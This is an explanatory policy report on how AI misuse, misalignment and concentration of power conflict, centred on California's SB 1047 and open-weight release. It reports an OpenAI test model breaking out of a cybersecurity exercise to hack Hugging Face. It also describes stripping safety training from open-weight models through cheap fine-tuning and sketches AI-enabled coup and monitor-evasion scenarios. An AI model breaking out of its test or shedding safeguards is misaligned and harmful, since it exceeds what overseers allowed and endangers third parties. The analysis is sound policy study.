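# Policy disputes in which AI misuse, misalignment and concentration of power pulled in different directions

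## What are the three worries, and how can a policy against one make another worse?

AI policy covers the laws, rules and government orders that determine who may build and use the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and on what terms. Most of the argument about it comes from three worries. *Misuse* means people using an AI system to do serious harm, for example with cyberattacks or biological weapons. *Misalignment* means an AI system pursuing aims its developers and users did not intend, at worst beyond human control. *Concentration of power* means a few companies, or one government, gaining control over advanced AI without others being able to check that control.

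Some measures help with all three worries, but many do not. Restricting access to a powerful model keeps it from criminals, but it also leaves the model with whoever controls access. Disputes of this sort have arisen over California's bill SB 1047, models that anyone may download, American limits on chip exports, a proposed requirement that cloud companies identify their customers, and a US order of June 2026 that took two Anthropic models offline.

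### Misuse, misalignment and concentration of power

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combined hacking software, written for testing an organisation's own defences, with cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploited, so the harm came more from the volume of attacks, which AI made faster, cheaper and more persistent. Evidence on biological weapons is thinner. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build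 such weapons. It is hard to judge how far the difficulty of getting materials still stops such people.

A clear case of misalignment came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked a real company during a test. The company was Hugging Face, an online repository where developers share models (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). An experimental model had broken out of a cybersecurity test to get there (Hall, *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*). It is unclear what this implies about worse cases. Earlier that month, Barak (2026) had argued in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that current models fail in ways connected to the task they are doing. For example, an over-eager model might break a rule that the user would have wanted it to keep. Barak calls this bounded misalignment and distinguishes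 it from a model covertly pursuing a long-term goal of its own, which current models do not seem to do but later ones might. The Hugging Face incident looks like the milder, bounded kind because the model broke out during a hacking exercise.

Most of the harm feared from concentration of power has not happened yet. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. These figures show who could hold such power, but they are not evidence that anyone has abused it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how abuse might happen. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse orders, but sufficiently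 capable AI systems that obey one person could replace them. Company heads or officials might also claim sole access to the strongest systems on security grounds. The argument assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning. But the use of security to justify sole access deserves attention well before AI reaches that level, because security is also the usual reason for restricting access to prevent misuse.

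The categories can overlap. AI Impacts' *Misalignment and misuse* describes a hypothetical case in which business owners knowingly let AI systems put all the universe's resources into their firms. The outcome reflects the machines' strange values, but people chose it. Reducing one danger can also increase another. An AI that reliably does what people tell it is less likely to escape control, but more useful to a criminal or a would-be autocrat. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *The AGI alignment tradeoff* that there is such a tension between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse, though they hold that some alignment methods could in principle avoid making misuse easier.

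### What publishing a model's weights changes

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a *weight*. Training adjusts the weights until the network produces useful output, so the finished weights contain most of what the developer paid for. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The developer of a *closed model* keeps the weights private, and users send requests to the model through an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an *open-weight model*. People often call these models "open source", but the term is loose because most of their developers don't release the training data and code.

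A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. That August, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI cannot reverse that release in the same way. Hosting sites can delete the files, which deters casual users, but private copies remain, and a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it.

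Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they also run filters that catch bad requests or answers. Someone who has the weights can leave the filters out. Refusals take a little more work to remove, but it can be done by *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Hugging Face already hosts thousands of models whose guardrails were deliberately removed, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Researchers have also stripped protections from closed models through a developer's own fine-tuning service, but the developer can shut that service down.

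The most promising defence is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times more effective at preventing malicious fine-tuning than defences added later, though it may also weaken useful abilities. Results vary with the method. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering sharply cut models' knowledge of biological risks, and one in which it failed on gpt-oss. A model's size also gives some protection. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open models need costly hardware and expertise to run and retrain, so the danger comes mostly from well-funded groups.

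The developer also can no longer see who uses the model or how. A company that serves a closed model can check who its customers are, watch for suspicious requests and cut people off. It can't do any of this once the model runs on somebody else's computer, and investigators have trouble tracing harm to its source. The same privacy appeals to a hospital that wants to keep patient records in the building.

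Publishing a model's weights has other benefits too. Outside researchers can examine the model itself instead of relying on its answers and the developer's word, and some work on how models reason is impossible without the weights. Smaller firms can build on a model they could never have afforded to train, which brings competition, and users need not depend on a single supplier. Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that guardrails on a closed model stymied Hugging Face's response team during the July break-in, and that the team turned to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face has a reason to favor openness, since its business is sharing models, but the obstacle was real.

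The effect of open release on misalignment is less clear. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse. Z.ai, which co-wrote their framework, has an interest in that conclusion. Open release could make misalignment worse if a published model turns out to be able to evade monitoring, since products built on it would have the same flaw and nobody could withdraw the model. But the researchers best placed to find such a flaw may be outsiders who need access to the weights.

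### Control, distribution and racing

Barak describes an underlying choice between control and distribution. Control is meant to prevent misuse by letting fewer people use the strongest models and publishing less research. Those who fear concentrated power have reason to prefer distribution, with many suppliers, wide access, and courts, legislators and journalists who have AI as good as the executive's.

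Controls on AI also tend to expand. Toner explains why in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The cost of building the very best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any given level of ability falls fast. An ability that once took a world-class computing cluster often needs only a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. A government can therefore monitor the frontier by watching a handful of companies, but to keep a particular dangerous ability from everybody, it has to watch more people each year, and does it less well. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that real enforcement would require licences for models and limits on open weights, which would give government a lasting say over what people may build and publish.

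This objection is strong against permanent restriction but much weaker against delay. Toner supports temporarily holding back new abilities so that defenders can prepare, but concedes that very fast progress could leave them too little time. Kapoor and Narayanan, who estimate that the best open models are only months behind closed ones, would focus on strengthening defences instead. Toner also excludes AI takeover from the argument, because societies have long experience adapting to dangerous tools but none dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

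Rivalry makes these choices harder. *Race dynamics* are the pressure on rival developers or states to move faster and take less care because they fear falling behind. Suppose two companies each want three more months to test a new model. If each expects the other to release first, both cut the testing short, even if neither is reckless. States face the same pressure, especially over military systems. *The cruel trade-off between AI misuse and AI x-risk concerns*, a 2023 post, observes that a developer that mainly fears misuse, and thinks itself more moral than its rivals, also has a reason to race. The haste then raises the risk of accidents. A central question about chip controls is whether a longer lead makes the leader more careful or just makes the pursuer move faster.

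### The policy tools in dispute

A *compute threshold* is a legal cutoff based on the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers whose models exceed it have duties such as testing or reporting. The cutoff is easy to apply, but training a model to a given level of ability takes less calculation over time, so a fixed cutoff exempts increasingly capable models.

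*Developer liability* makes a company legally responsible for harm that its model causes, or for failing to take proper care. The aim is to give companies a financial reason to be careful. If a model's weights are open and someone else has modified it, it is unclear who should be liable.

An *export control* requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology can go to foreign places or people. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls. Its AI controls have mostly covered advanced chips, though it can use the same power to control models.

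A customer identification rule, also called a *know-your-customer (KYC) rule*, requires a business to verify who its customers are and to keep or report records about them. The disputed proposal would apply this rule to cloud companies, which rent out computing power. Someone who cannot buy advanced chips may still be able to rent them.

The table shows the direction in which people usually claim each tool pushes. The disputes test those claims.

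| Tool | Misuse | Misalignment | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Reduces it: the most capable models get tests before release | Reduces it: scrutiny falls on the largest training runs, where new behaviour may first appear | Both ways: small developers escape the duties, but large firms can best afford them |
| Developer liability | Reduces it: a developer who may have to pay takes more care | Reduces it: the same incentive covers harm that no user intended | Worsens it: developers who cannot control later changes may stop publishing weights |
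| Export controls | Reduces it: hostile states get fewer chips, though small groups need few | Both ways: a lead may buy time for safety, or rivals may race harder | Both ways: fewer countries reach the frontier, but an authoritarian rival may be among those shut out |
| Customer identification | Reduces it: investigators can trace who rented the computing power | Little claimed: a customer's name reveals nothing about a model's behaviour | Worsens it: governments and large cloud firms learn more about everyone else |

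People often raise misalignment less in public than in private. Toner finds that many who call for tight limits on access cite misuse, because worrying about hackers and bioterrorists sounds more respectable than worrying about an AI takeover. When pressed a little, they often turn out to be at least as worried about takeover, and to want a delay of a year or two. Their opponents, meanwhile, have been arguing against permanent control.

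## What would California's SB 1047 have required?

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required the developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers, publish a safety plan and follow it. Its author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. According to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy (2024), the Assembly passed the final version by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it.

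Supporters argued for the bill in public mostly on grounds of misuse. The opening findings of the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), mention weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but no AI system acting on its own. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, added only "automated crime". But misalignment was also one of the reasons for the bill. That June, an analysis for legislators, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), presented the bill as a response to a loss of control that might end in human extinction.

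### Who counted as a developer

The bill applied to *covered models*, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, based on average cloud prices when training began. Salaries and data did not count towards the cost. Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) points out that the 10^26 threshold matched the one in President Biden's executive order on AI. The committee estimated that the most advanced models of mid-2024 had used roughly a tenth as much computing, so the bill was aimed at the next generation of models.

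The bill defined a *developer* as whoever first trained a covered model. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model also counted as the developer of a new one if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Firms that only built products on a covered model had no duties under the bill, and neither did people whose fine-tuning fell below either threshold.

From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could change the operation counts but not the dollar figures, which would only rise with inflation. Fixing the dollar figures protected small companies, which addressed the concern about concentration of power, but it also limited what the state could do about misuse and misalignment. Zvi Mowshowitz predicted in *Guide to SB 1047* that by 2027 computing would be cheap enough for the dollar figures to decide most cases. The agency could then exempt more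 models but could not extend the law to cheaper ones. If a model costing $60 million turned out to be dangerous, the legislature would have to pass another law to cover it.

SB 1047 would not have applied to government bodies, because it defined a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental group. Its safety duties also would not have applied where they strictly conflicted with a developer's federal contract. The bill therefore would have done nothing to prevent a government monopoly on advanced AI.

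### The harms in question

Most of the bill's duties referred to a *critical harm*, which could take four forms. The first two were mainly about misuse. One was mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The other was mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for.

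The third form of harm addressed misalignment. It covered mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it with intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The clause did not require proof that the model had an aim of its own, which would be very hard to establish in court. It also covered some misuse, such as a criminal deliberately setting an AI agent loose. The fourth form was a catch-all for other grave harms to public safety of similar severity. None of the four forms described a company gaining power that others could not check.

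The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, gives an example of what would still count. A model pieces together obscure virology papers well enough for someone to make and release a biological weapon. The papers may be public, but few people could put them together. The developer's own conduct also had to cause or materially enable the harm. If an attacker could have done the same damage just as easily without the model, the developer was not responsible.

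### What developers had to do

To guard against misuse, the bill would have required developers to protect a model from theft and tampering, including by skilled and well-funded attackers, before training began.

The developer would also have had to be able to carry out a *full shutdown*, which meant promptly stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. This duty addressed misalignment most directly, because a company might need to stop a model that nobody had misused. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms that a company that had published its weights would have had no duty to shut down copies it did not control. Mowshowitz, who backed the bill, regarded this as a special exemption for open models and a potentially disastrous one, since nobody could recall a published model that began to act dangerously.

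The third duty before training would have been to write a *safety and security protocol*. The protocol had to describe the developer's protections, its tests for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check compliance. The tests had to account for changes others might later make to the model, such as fine-tuning it or removing its safeguards. Companies could choose their own methods. They had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets, confidential information and public safety, and show the full version to the state Attorney General on request.

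A second set of duties would have applied before a developer released a model or used it for anything beyond training and testing. The developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, add safeguards, and try to ensure that investigators could trace the model's actions back to it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have used or released the model. A company could not have avoided these rules by using a powerful model only in-house, which matters for misalignment because a model with unintended aims could do damage before any customer had access to it.

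Safeguards would have had to meet the standard of *reasonable care*, which in negligence law means the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. Earlier drafts had asked for "reasonable assurance", which sounded closer to a guarantee. A court would have considered how good the company's protocol was, whether the company had followed it, how thoroughly it had investigated the risks, and how its precautions compared with those of firms with similar models. A careful company would therefore have raised the standard for its rivals, but if all the companies cut corners in a race, each could have defended its precautions as no worse than the others'.

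Several clauses would have let outsiders check a developer's work. From 2026, developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would also have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about a safety incident, such as stolen weights, a failure of controls, or a model acting without a user's request. An event would have counted only if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI model is the kind of incident this rule was meant to cover, though it is debatable whether the break-in demonstrably raised that risk.

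The bill would have protected employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers from retaliation for reporting dangers to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. This protection would have applied even if the company had broken no law or the model was too small for the bill to cover. Whistleblowing could help with misuse, misalignment and concentration of power, because it would let the state learn what a company's managers already knew.

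### Penalties

The Attorney General would have been the main enforcer. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, and asked a court for an injunction, an order to change or stop what the company was doing.

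A developer that ignored its duties but had not yet hurt or endangered anyone would therefore have faced no large fine. Before any harm or danger arose, the Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge to grant an injunction, and judges set a high bar. Calvin explains that the sponsors accepted this limit on fines in August 2024 to calm fears of premature enforcement. Mowshowitz found the concession frightening, given the size of the possible harms. A fine after the event works poorly against a catastrophe that would cost more than the company could ever pay.

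### Customers of large computing clusters

The bill placed duties on anyone who operated a *computing cluster*, because someone could rent one to train a covered model without attracting attention. It defined a cluster as a group of machines with very fast connections and a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster that size would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

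When any customer, American or foreign, used enough computing to train a covered model, SB 1047 would have required the operator of the computing cluster to record the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose. The operator would also have had to assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, and repeat the check each time the customer used that much computing again. It would have had to log the internet addresses from which the customer connected, keep records of its checks for seven years, and be able to shut down the machines the customer was using. Fines could have reached $50,000 for a first violation and $10 million in total for related violations.

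The identity checks were aimed at misuse and evasion, while the shutdown requirement could also have helped with a misaligned model. The clause was weakest on concentration of power, because some of the largest cloud companies develop AI themselves and would have had to ask potential competitors about their plans. It is less clear how much the state would have learned. According to the supporters' summary, the Attorney General could have demanded records of an operator's procedures but not the customer files. The bill refers only to "appropriate records of actions taken", which a court could have read more broadly.

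### CalCompute and the oversight board

The bill addressed concentration of power more directly through CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, preferably within the University of California. Wiener's office said it would let startups, researchers and community groups help develop large AI systems. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, supported the bill as a way to hold large technology companies to account for their "unchecked power".

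The bill would have set up a 14-person consortium to plan the cluster, not build it. The plan, due by 2026, would have included the likely cost and possible funding sources, and even this work depended on the legislature providing funds. An earlier draft, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), contained a stronger measure that was later removed. It would have required developers and cluster operators to publish uniform prices and avoid anti-competitive discrimination over access.

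The bill would also have created the Board of Frontier Models, a nine-member body that would have had to approve the operation counts, the auditing rules and the state's safety guidance before they took effect. One seat was for a member of the open-source community, who could have spoken up for people who share and modify models but would have had only one of the nine votes. Other seats were for a member of the AI industry and for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. No member could have a financial interest in a company that the board regulated.

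### A worked example

Under the bill, a company that spent $150 million on computing to train a model with 4 × 10^26 operations, then published the weights, would have been a developer with all the duties described above. The bill would have allowed it to publish if it had tested the model, taken reasonable care over safeguards and found no unreasonable risk of critical harm.

One group downloads the company's model and fine-tunes it for $2 million. The group is not a developer and has no duties under the bill. An attacker then uses the group's version to cause $600 million of damage to a power grid. The company is liable under the bill only if its model materially enabled the attack and it had broken one of its duties, for example by never testing whether fine-tuning could unlock such an attack. The Attorney General could then seek a fine of up to $15 million for a first violation, as well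 as damages, which could be far larger. The company could not use its licence to pass this liability on to the group, because the bill voided such terms. Whether or not the company was liable under the bill, the attacker would be liable under ordinary law, as would the group if it was careless.

The bill used the term *covered model derivative* for altered copies that remained the original developer's responsibility. But its clause on fine-tuned copies, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024) reproduces, mentions only those that cost *more* than $10 million to fine-tune. Read literally, the clause leaves out the $2 million version. This was probably a drafting error, since the June draft of the clause had no dollar figure. Mowshowitz took the original developer to be responsible for cheap fine-tunes, and a court would probably have agreed,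 because the bill required courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes.

Another group spends $12 million. At the price the company paid, this buys 3.2 × 10^25 operations, just enough to make the group a developer. The group must write its own protocol before it starts, then test the result, hire auditors and report incidents. If its model causes a critical harm, the Attorney General would look first at the group. The company might still be liable, because its own protocol had to consider whether others could use its model to create another dangerous covered model, and the bill did not expressly release it from liability if it had been careless about that.

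The result also depends on the price of computing. If the company's $150 million had bought only 2 × 10^26 operations, the second group's $12 million would have bought 1.6 × 10^25 at that price. The group would then have no duties under the bill, and the company would remain responsible for the altered model. Short accounts of the bill, such as Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI Safety Bill*, often gave only the $10 million figure and so missed this case.

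The original developer would thus have been responsible for a wide range of changes made by other people. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted in June that anyone could guarantee a model would stay safe after all such changes. It cited OpenAI's statement that 50 to 100 training examples are enough to start changing a model's behaviour. Training on so few examples takes far less computing than the limit of 3 × 10^25 operations. The later change to reasonable care meant that developers no longer had to come close to guaranteeing safety, but before publishing a model's weights they would still have had to judge how much risk from other people's changes was reasonable.

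## Why did open-source developers fight SB 1047, and did the bill's text bear them out?

Open-source developers opposed SB 1047 mainly because they expected companies to stop publishing powerful models if the law held them responsible for what strangers did with the weights. Much of this criticism was accurate when the bill appeared in February 2024. Amendments had addressed most of it by the end of August, but not the central objection, because a company that published its weights would still have had to take reasonable care over later changes to the model that it could neither see nor reverse.

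Fortune (2024) reported in July that the Senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May and that lobbying had since intensified. Both sides argued mostly about misuse and concentration of power, and open-source developers hardly mentioned misalignment in their objections. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, complained in a letter released by House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that the bill addressed "hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring proven problems such as discrimination and misinformation.

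### How the bill changed

According to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, legislators amended the bill every month from March to August, so people were often arguing about different versions. For example, *AI Safety Regulation Gets Real, Part II*, a commentary in the newsletter Accountable AI, defended the August standard of reasonable care but quoted a shutdown clause that legislators had replaced in June. The table starts with the February text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The June column shows the changes the Assembly privacy committee proposed.

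| Provision | February 2024 | June 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes made by others | The original developer had duties over every altered copy | Anyone who fine-tuned a model with 3 × 10^25 operations became its developer | The fine-tuning also had to cost more than $10 million |
| Full shutdown | Copies under the control of "a person" | Copies under the developer's control | The same limit, in clearer words |
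| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance", with an exemption for models that looked safe in advance | "Reasonable assurance", with no exemption | "Reasonable care" |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division, which could charge fees | The division, under a five-member board | No division; an existing agency and a nine-member board |
| Prices | Uniform public prices for covered models and computing clusters | Kept, but clusters could offer discounts to public bodies and researchers | Removed |

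### Answering for strangers

Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, compared an AI model to an electric motor in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024). The same motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argued that if the law made manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research company Answer.AI, had made a similar point that April in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*. He argued that the developer of a word processor can't ensure that nobody uses it for harm, and that if the law demanded this of general-purpose tools, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could make them.

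They had reason to worry about the February text. Before releasing a model that might be dangerous, a developer had to adopt reasonable safeguards against anyone using it to cause a critical harm, no matter how much other people had altered it. Even so, the motor analogy overstated the problem. A company that had adopted reasonable safeguards would not have broken this duty merely because somebody got past them. The August amendments also spared a developer whose model had given the attacker no real help. They would have protected the motor manufacturer too, since a bomb-maker can buy another motor.

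Protecting toolmakers in this way can weaken the rules on misalignment. Early versions of the bill excluded harms that would have been about as easy to cause without a covered model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that the bill might not cover a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its maker could have stabbed people just as easily without it. In June the committee narrowed the exception so that it covered only harm from publicly accessible information.

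By then Wiener had offered open-source developers a concession. A model's original developer would no longer be responsible for it once someone else had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of its original training compute. Howard replied in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) that far less was enough to transform a model. When asked about Taiwan, the Chinese open-weight model Qwen 2 72B called it an inseparable part of China. Dolphin, a version that other developers made using about 0.03% of the original training time, described Taiwan as a sovereign state with a disputed status. If the 25% rule had applied to Qwen, its developer would still have been responsible for Dolphin's behaviour.

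Howard's example shows that fine-tuning can cheaply change what a model is willing to say, but not that it can cheaply add new skills. The blogger Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, relied on this difference in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* (Astral Codex Ten). He argued that if tests showed a model could not help make a nuclear weapon, its developer could publish it, because other people could change its character but not its basic intelligence. On this view, the danger comes from models that have the ability but refuse to use it.

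The later thresholds did not solve Howard's problem. Calvin presented the $10 million minimum as protection for the open-source ecosystem, and it did protect people who alter models. But it also let others do more fine-tuning without becoming developers themselves, so the original company had to plan for a wider range of changes.

Some objections misread the bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener on 2 August that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. Under the committee's June definition, however, people who modified a model became developers only if they did a great deal of fine-tuning. The firm also said that at least three existing models exceeded the fine-tuning threshold, but the threshold did not apply to them because their developers had used that much computing power to train them from scratch. The firm was right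 that the fine-tuning rule had no minimum cost, and legislators added one in August.

### Would the shutdown duty have banned open release?

The February text required developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model on devices under the control of "a person", but did not specify which person. Read literally, that could have included anyone who had downloaded the model, so no company could have published weights unless the model qualified for the exemption. Alexander admitted that the wording was ambiguous but reported that Wiener's office meant only the company's own copies. The commentary in Accountable AI also supported the bill but called the original wording incompatible with open models.

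The first attempt to fix the shutdown requirement excluded models that people had received under a licence "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis", a roundabout way of describing an open licence. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that this wording was needlessly difficult to interpret. The committee agreed to simplify it and limited the requirement to copies that the developer controlled. In its analysis, the committee assured the open-source community that the models they downloaded would contain no "immutable kill switch".

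Lofgren nevertheless warned in August that the bill would require kill switches and that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model whose developer could turn it off. By then her warning was wrong about downloaded weights, and although it was true of closed models, their developers can already cut customers off. The bill did still provide one way to stop open models, because the shutdown duty on cloud companies also covered models that their biggest customers had downloaded.

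### Vague standards and firms with lawyers

Andreessen Horowitz argued that large software companies had "armies of lawyers" to handle the bill's requirements, while startups would have to pay for expensive outside counsel. The policy analyst Dean Ball had identified the vaguest requirement in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, published in Hyperdimensional in February. It made developers implement all "covered guidance", including government guidance, industry best practice and standards generally recognised by experts in universities or nonprofits. Ball asked what would happen if these sources contradicted one another, and the bill had no provision for resolving such conflicts.

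Ball also noticed that the February text covered any model about as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, even if it took far fewer operations to train. Open-source developers are good at getting the same performance from less computing, so the rule would have applied to more and more small teams.

Legislators fixed both problems. By early June a model was covered only if its computing cost more than $100 million, and the committee then required developers only to *consider* official guidance. Lofgren was therefore out of date in August when she complained that firms would have to adhere to guidance that did not yet exist. When she and other House Democrats repeated the complaint in a joint letter, the bill's sponsors pointed out in *Setting the Record Straight* that the bill contained no such requirement. They added that the National Institute of Standards and Technology,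 a federal agency, had published detailed recommendations in July. Lofgren's objection about testing was stronger, because developers had no standard tests for determining with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm.

One successful objection made the bill stricter. To use the exemption for models that looked safe, developers had to judge a model before training it, which the Chamber of Commerce called a catch-22. The committee agreed that it was confusing to assess a model that did not yet exist and removed the exemption, so the full set of duties applied to every covered model.

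Ball's warning about prison was weaker. The February text required developers to certify their safety claims under penalty of perjury, and Ball wrote that anyone who turned out to be wrong would be guilty of a felony. Alexander pointed out that perjury means lying on purpose, so an honest mistake would not have counted. The August amendments removed the perjury clause.

The change to reasonable care drew a new complaint from Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute. In a comment on the *Open Letter* that asked Newsom to veto the bill, he predicted that companies would copy one another's safety practices because that would be the safest legal defence. A company that tried a better method would risk a lawsuit if the method failed. The bill gave this worry some support because it compared each developer with its rivals, but it also credited developers for thorough investigation, which gave them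 a reason to do more than copy.

Legal costs alone would probably not have kept small firms out. Alexander estimated that safety testing would add less than 1% to the cost of training a model large enough for the bill to cover. Andreessen Horowitz argued that startups routinely passed the $100 million threshold, but it cited the money they had raised rather than the computing they had used on a single model.

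### Regulating uses instead of models

Ng, Howard and Andreessen Horowitz all wanted the law to govern what people did with AI. Howard's proposal, the most precise of the three, distinguished *release* (giving other people a model's weights and code) from *deployment* (running the model in a system that can affect something). He reasoned that weights are only a list of numbers and cause no harm until somebody deploys them, so he wanted to regulate only deployment, including deployment inside the company that had trained the model.

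Such a law could have helped with misalignment. Howard counted a model as deployed if its developer connected it to outside systems during testing, so the law could have covered accidents like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. It would have done much less about misuse, because a criminal gang running a downloaded model in private would not follow rules on deployment. Howard conceded that other developers could always remove the safeguards from open-source software and that regulation could only define what was illegal.

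Andreessen Horowitz added that the law already banned biological weapons and large cyberattacks. Those bans apply to the attacker. SB 1047 would have required companies whose models could enable such an attack to take precautions beforehand. Those precautions matter most when the attacker is beyond the reach of American courts or does not fear them.

Howard also thought the June draft would not achieve its own aims. It defined an AI model as a system whose outputs can "influence physical or virtual environments". A newly trained language model only predicts missing words, so Howard argued that the bill would miss nearly all large models, and that closing the gap would block open release altogether. This reading was strained because predicted words can influence those environments once somebody acts on them. The final text used the phrase to define artificial intelligence in general and gave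 "artificial intelligence model" no separate definition.

### Concentration of power and the lost pricing rule

Howard argued that if companies stopped publishing their best models, a few large firms would control AI, and a failure at any of them could affect everyone. Safety would also suffer, because outside researchers would lose access to the weights. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, opponents ultimately feared that companies like Meta would close their models to reduce their liability. Startups that could not afford to train their own models would then have nothing to build on.

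The bill's cost thresholds spared small companies from the duties but did not resolve this objection. Lofgren pointed out that small companies had advanced models only because bigger ones had made them available. A rule that changed the decisions of one or two large publishers could therefore affect thousands of exempt firms.

It is hard to judge how likely Meta was to stop publishing its models. Alexander offered to bet that it would continue until they could make nuclear weapons or hack the power grid, but the bill was vetoed, so nobody could test this. Howard warned that restrictions in California would make Americans depend on Chinese open models. But by his own account, two Chinese models were already generally stronger than Meta's Llama 3 in June 2024, when no such restrictions existed.

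The uniform-pricing rule in the early drafts was aimed directly at market power. For example, it would have barred a company with a leading closed model from giving a favoured partner a secret discount. The rule would have made access to closed models fairer, but customers would have remained just as dependent on them, because companies could still have kept their weights private and set their own terms of service.

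Legislators removed the pricing rule in August. Calvin said they did so because startups and larger companies had raised concerns about unintended consequences. Startups may have had good reasons to object, since uniform prices could have ended the discounts that cloud companies offer them. But critics had accused the bill of entrenching the largest suppliers, and it no longer regulated how those suppliers priced access.

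### The duty that survived

The final text that the California Legislature passed limited the shutdown and incident-reporting requirements to copies that the developer controlled. It put no such limit on the duty to take reasonable care that altered copies did not cause a critical harm. It also barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that altered copies would cause one. MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) reported Wiener's assurance that developers would not be responsible if someone turned an open model into effectively a different one. That was true only of expensive fine-tuning, and the original developer's duties still covered models that others had fine-tuned cheaply.

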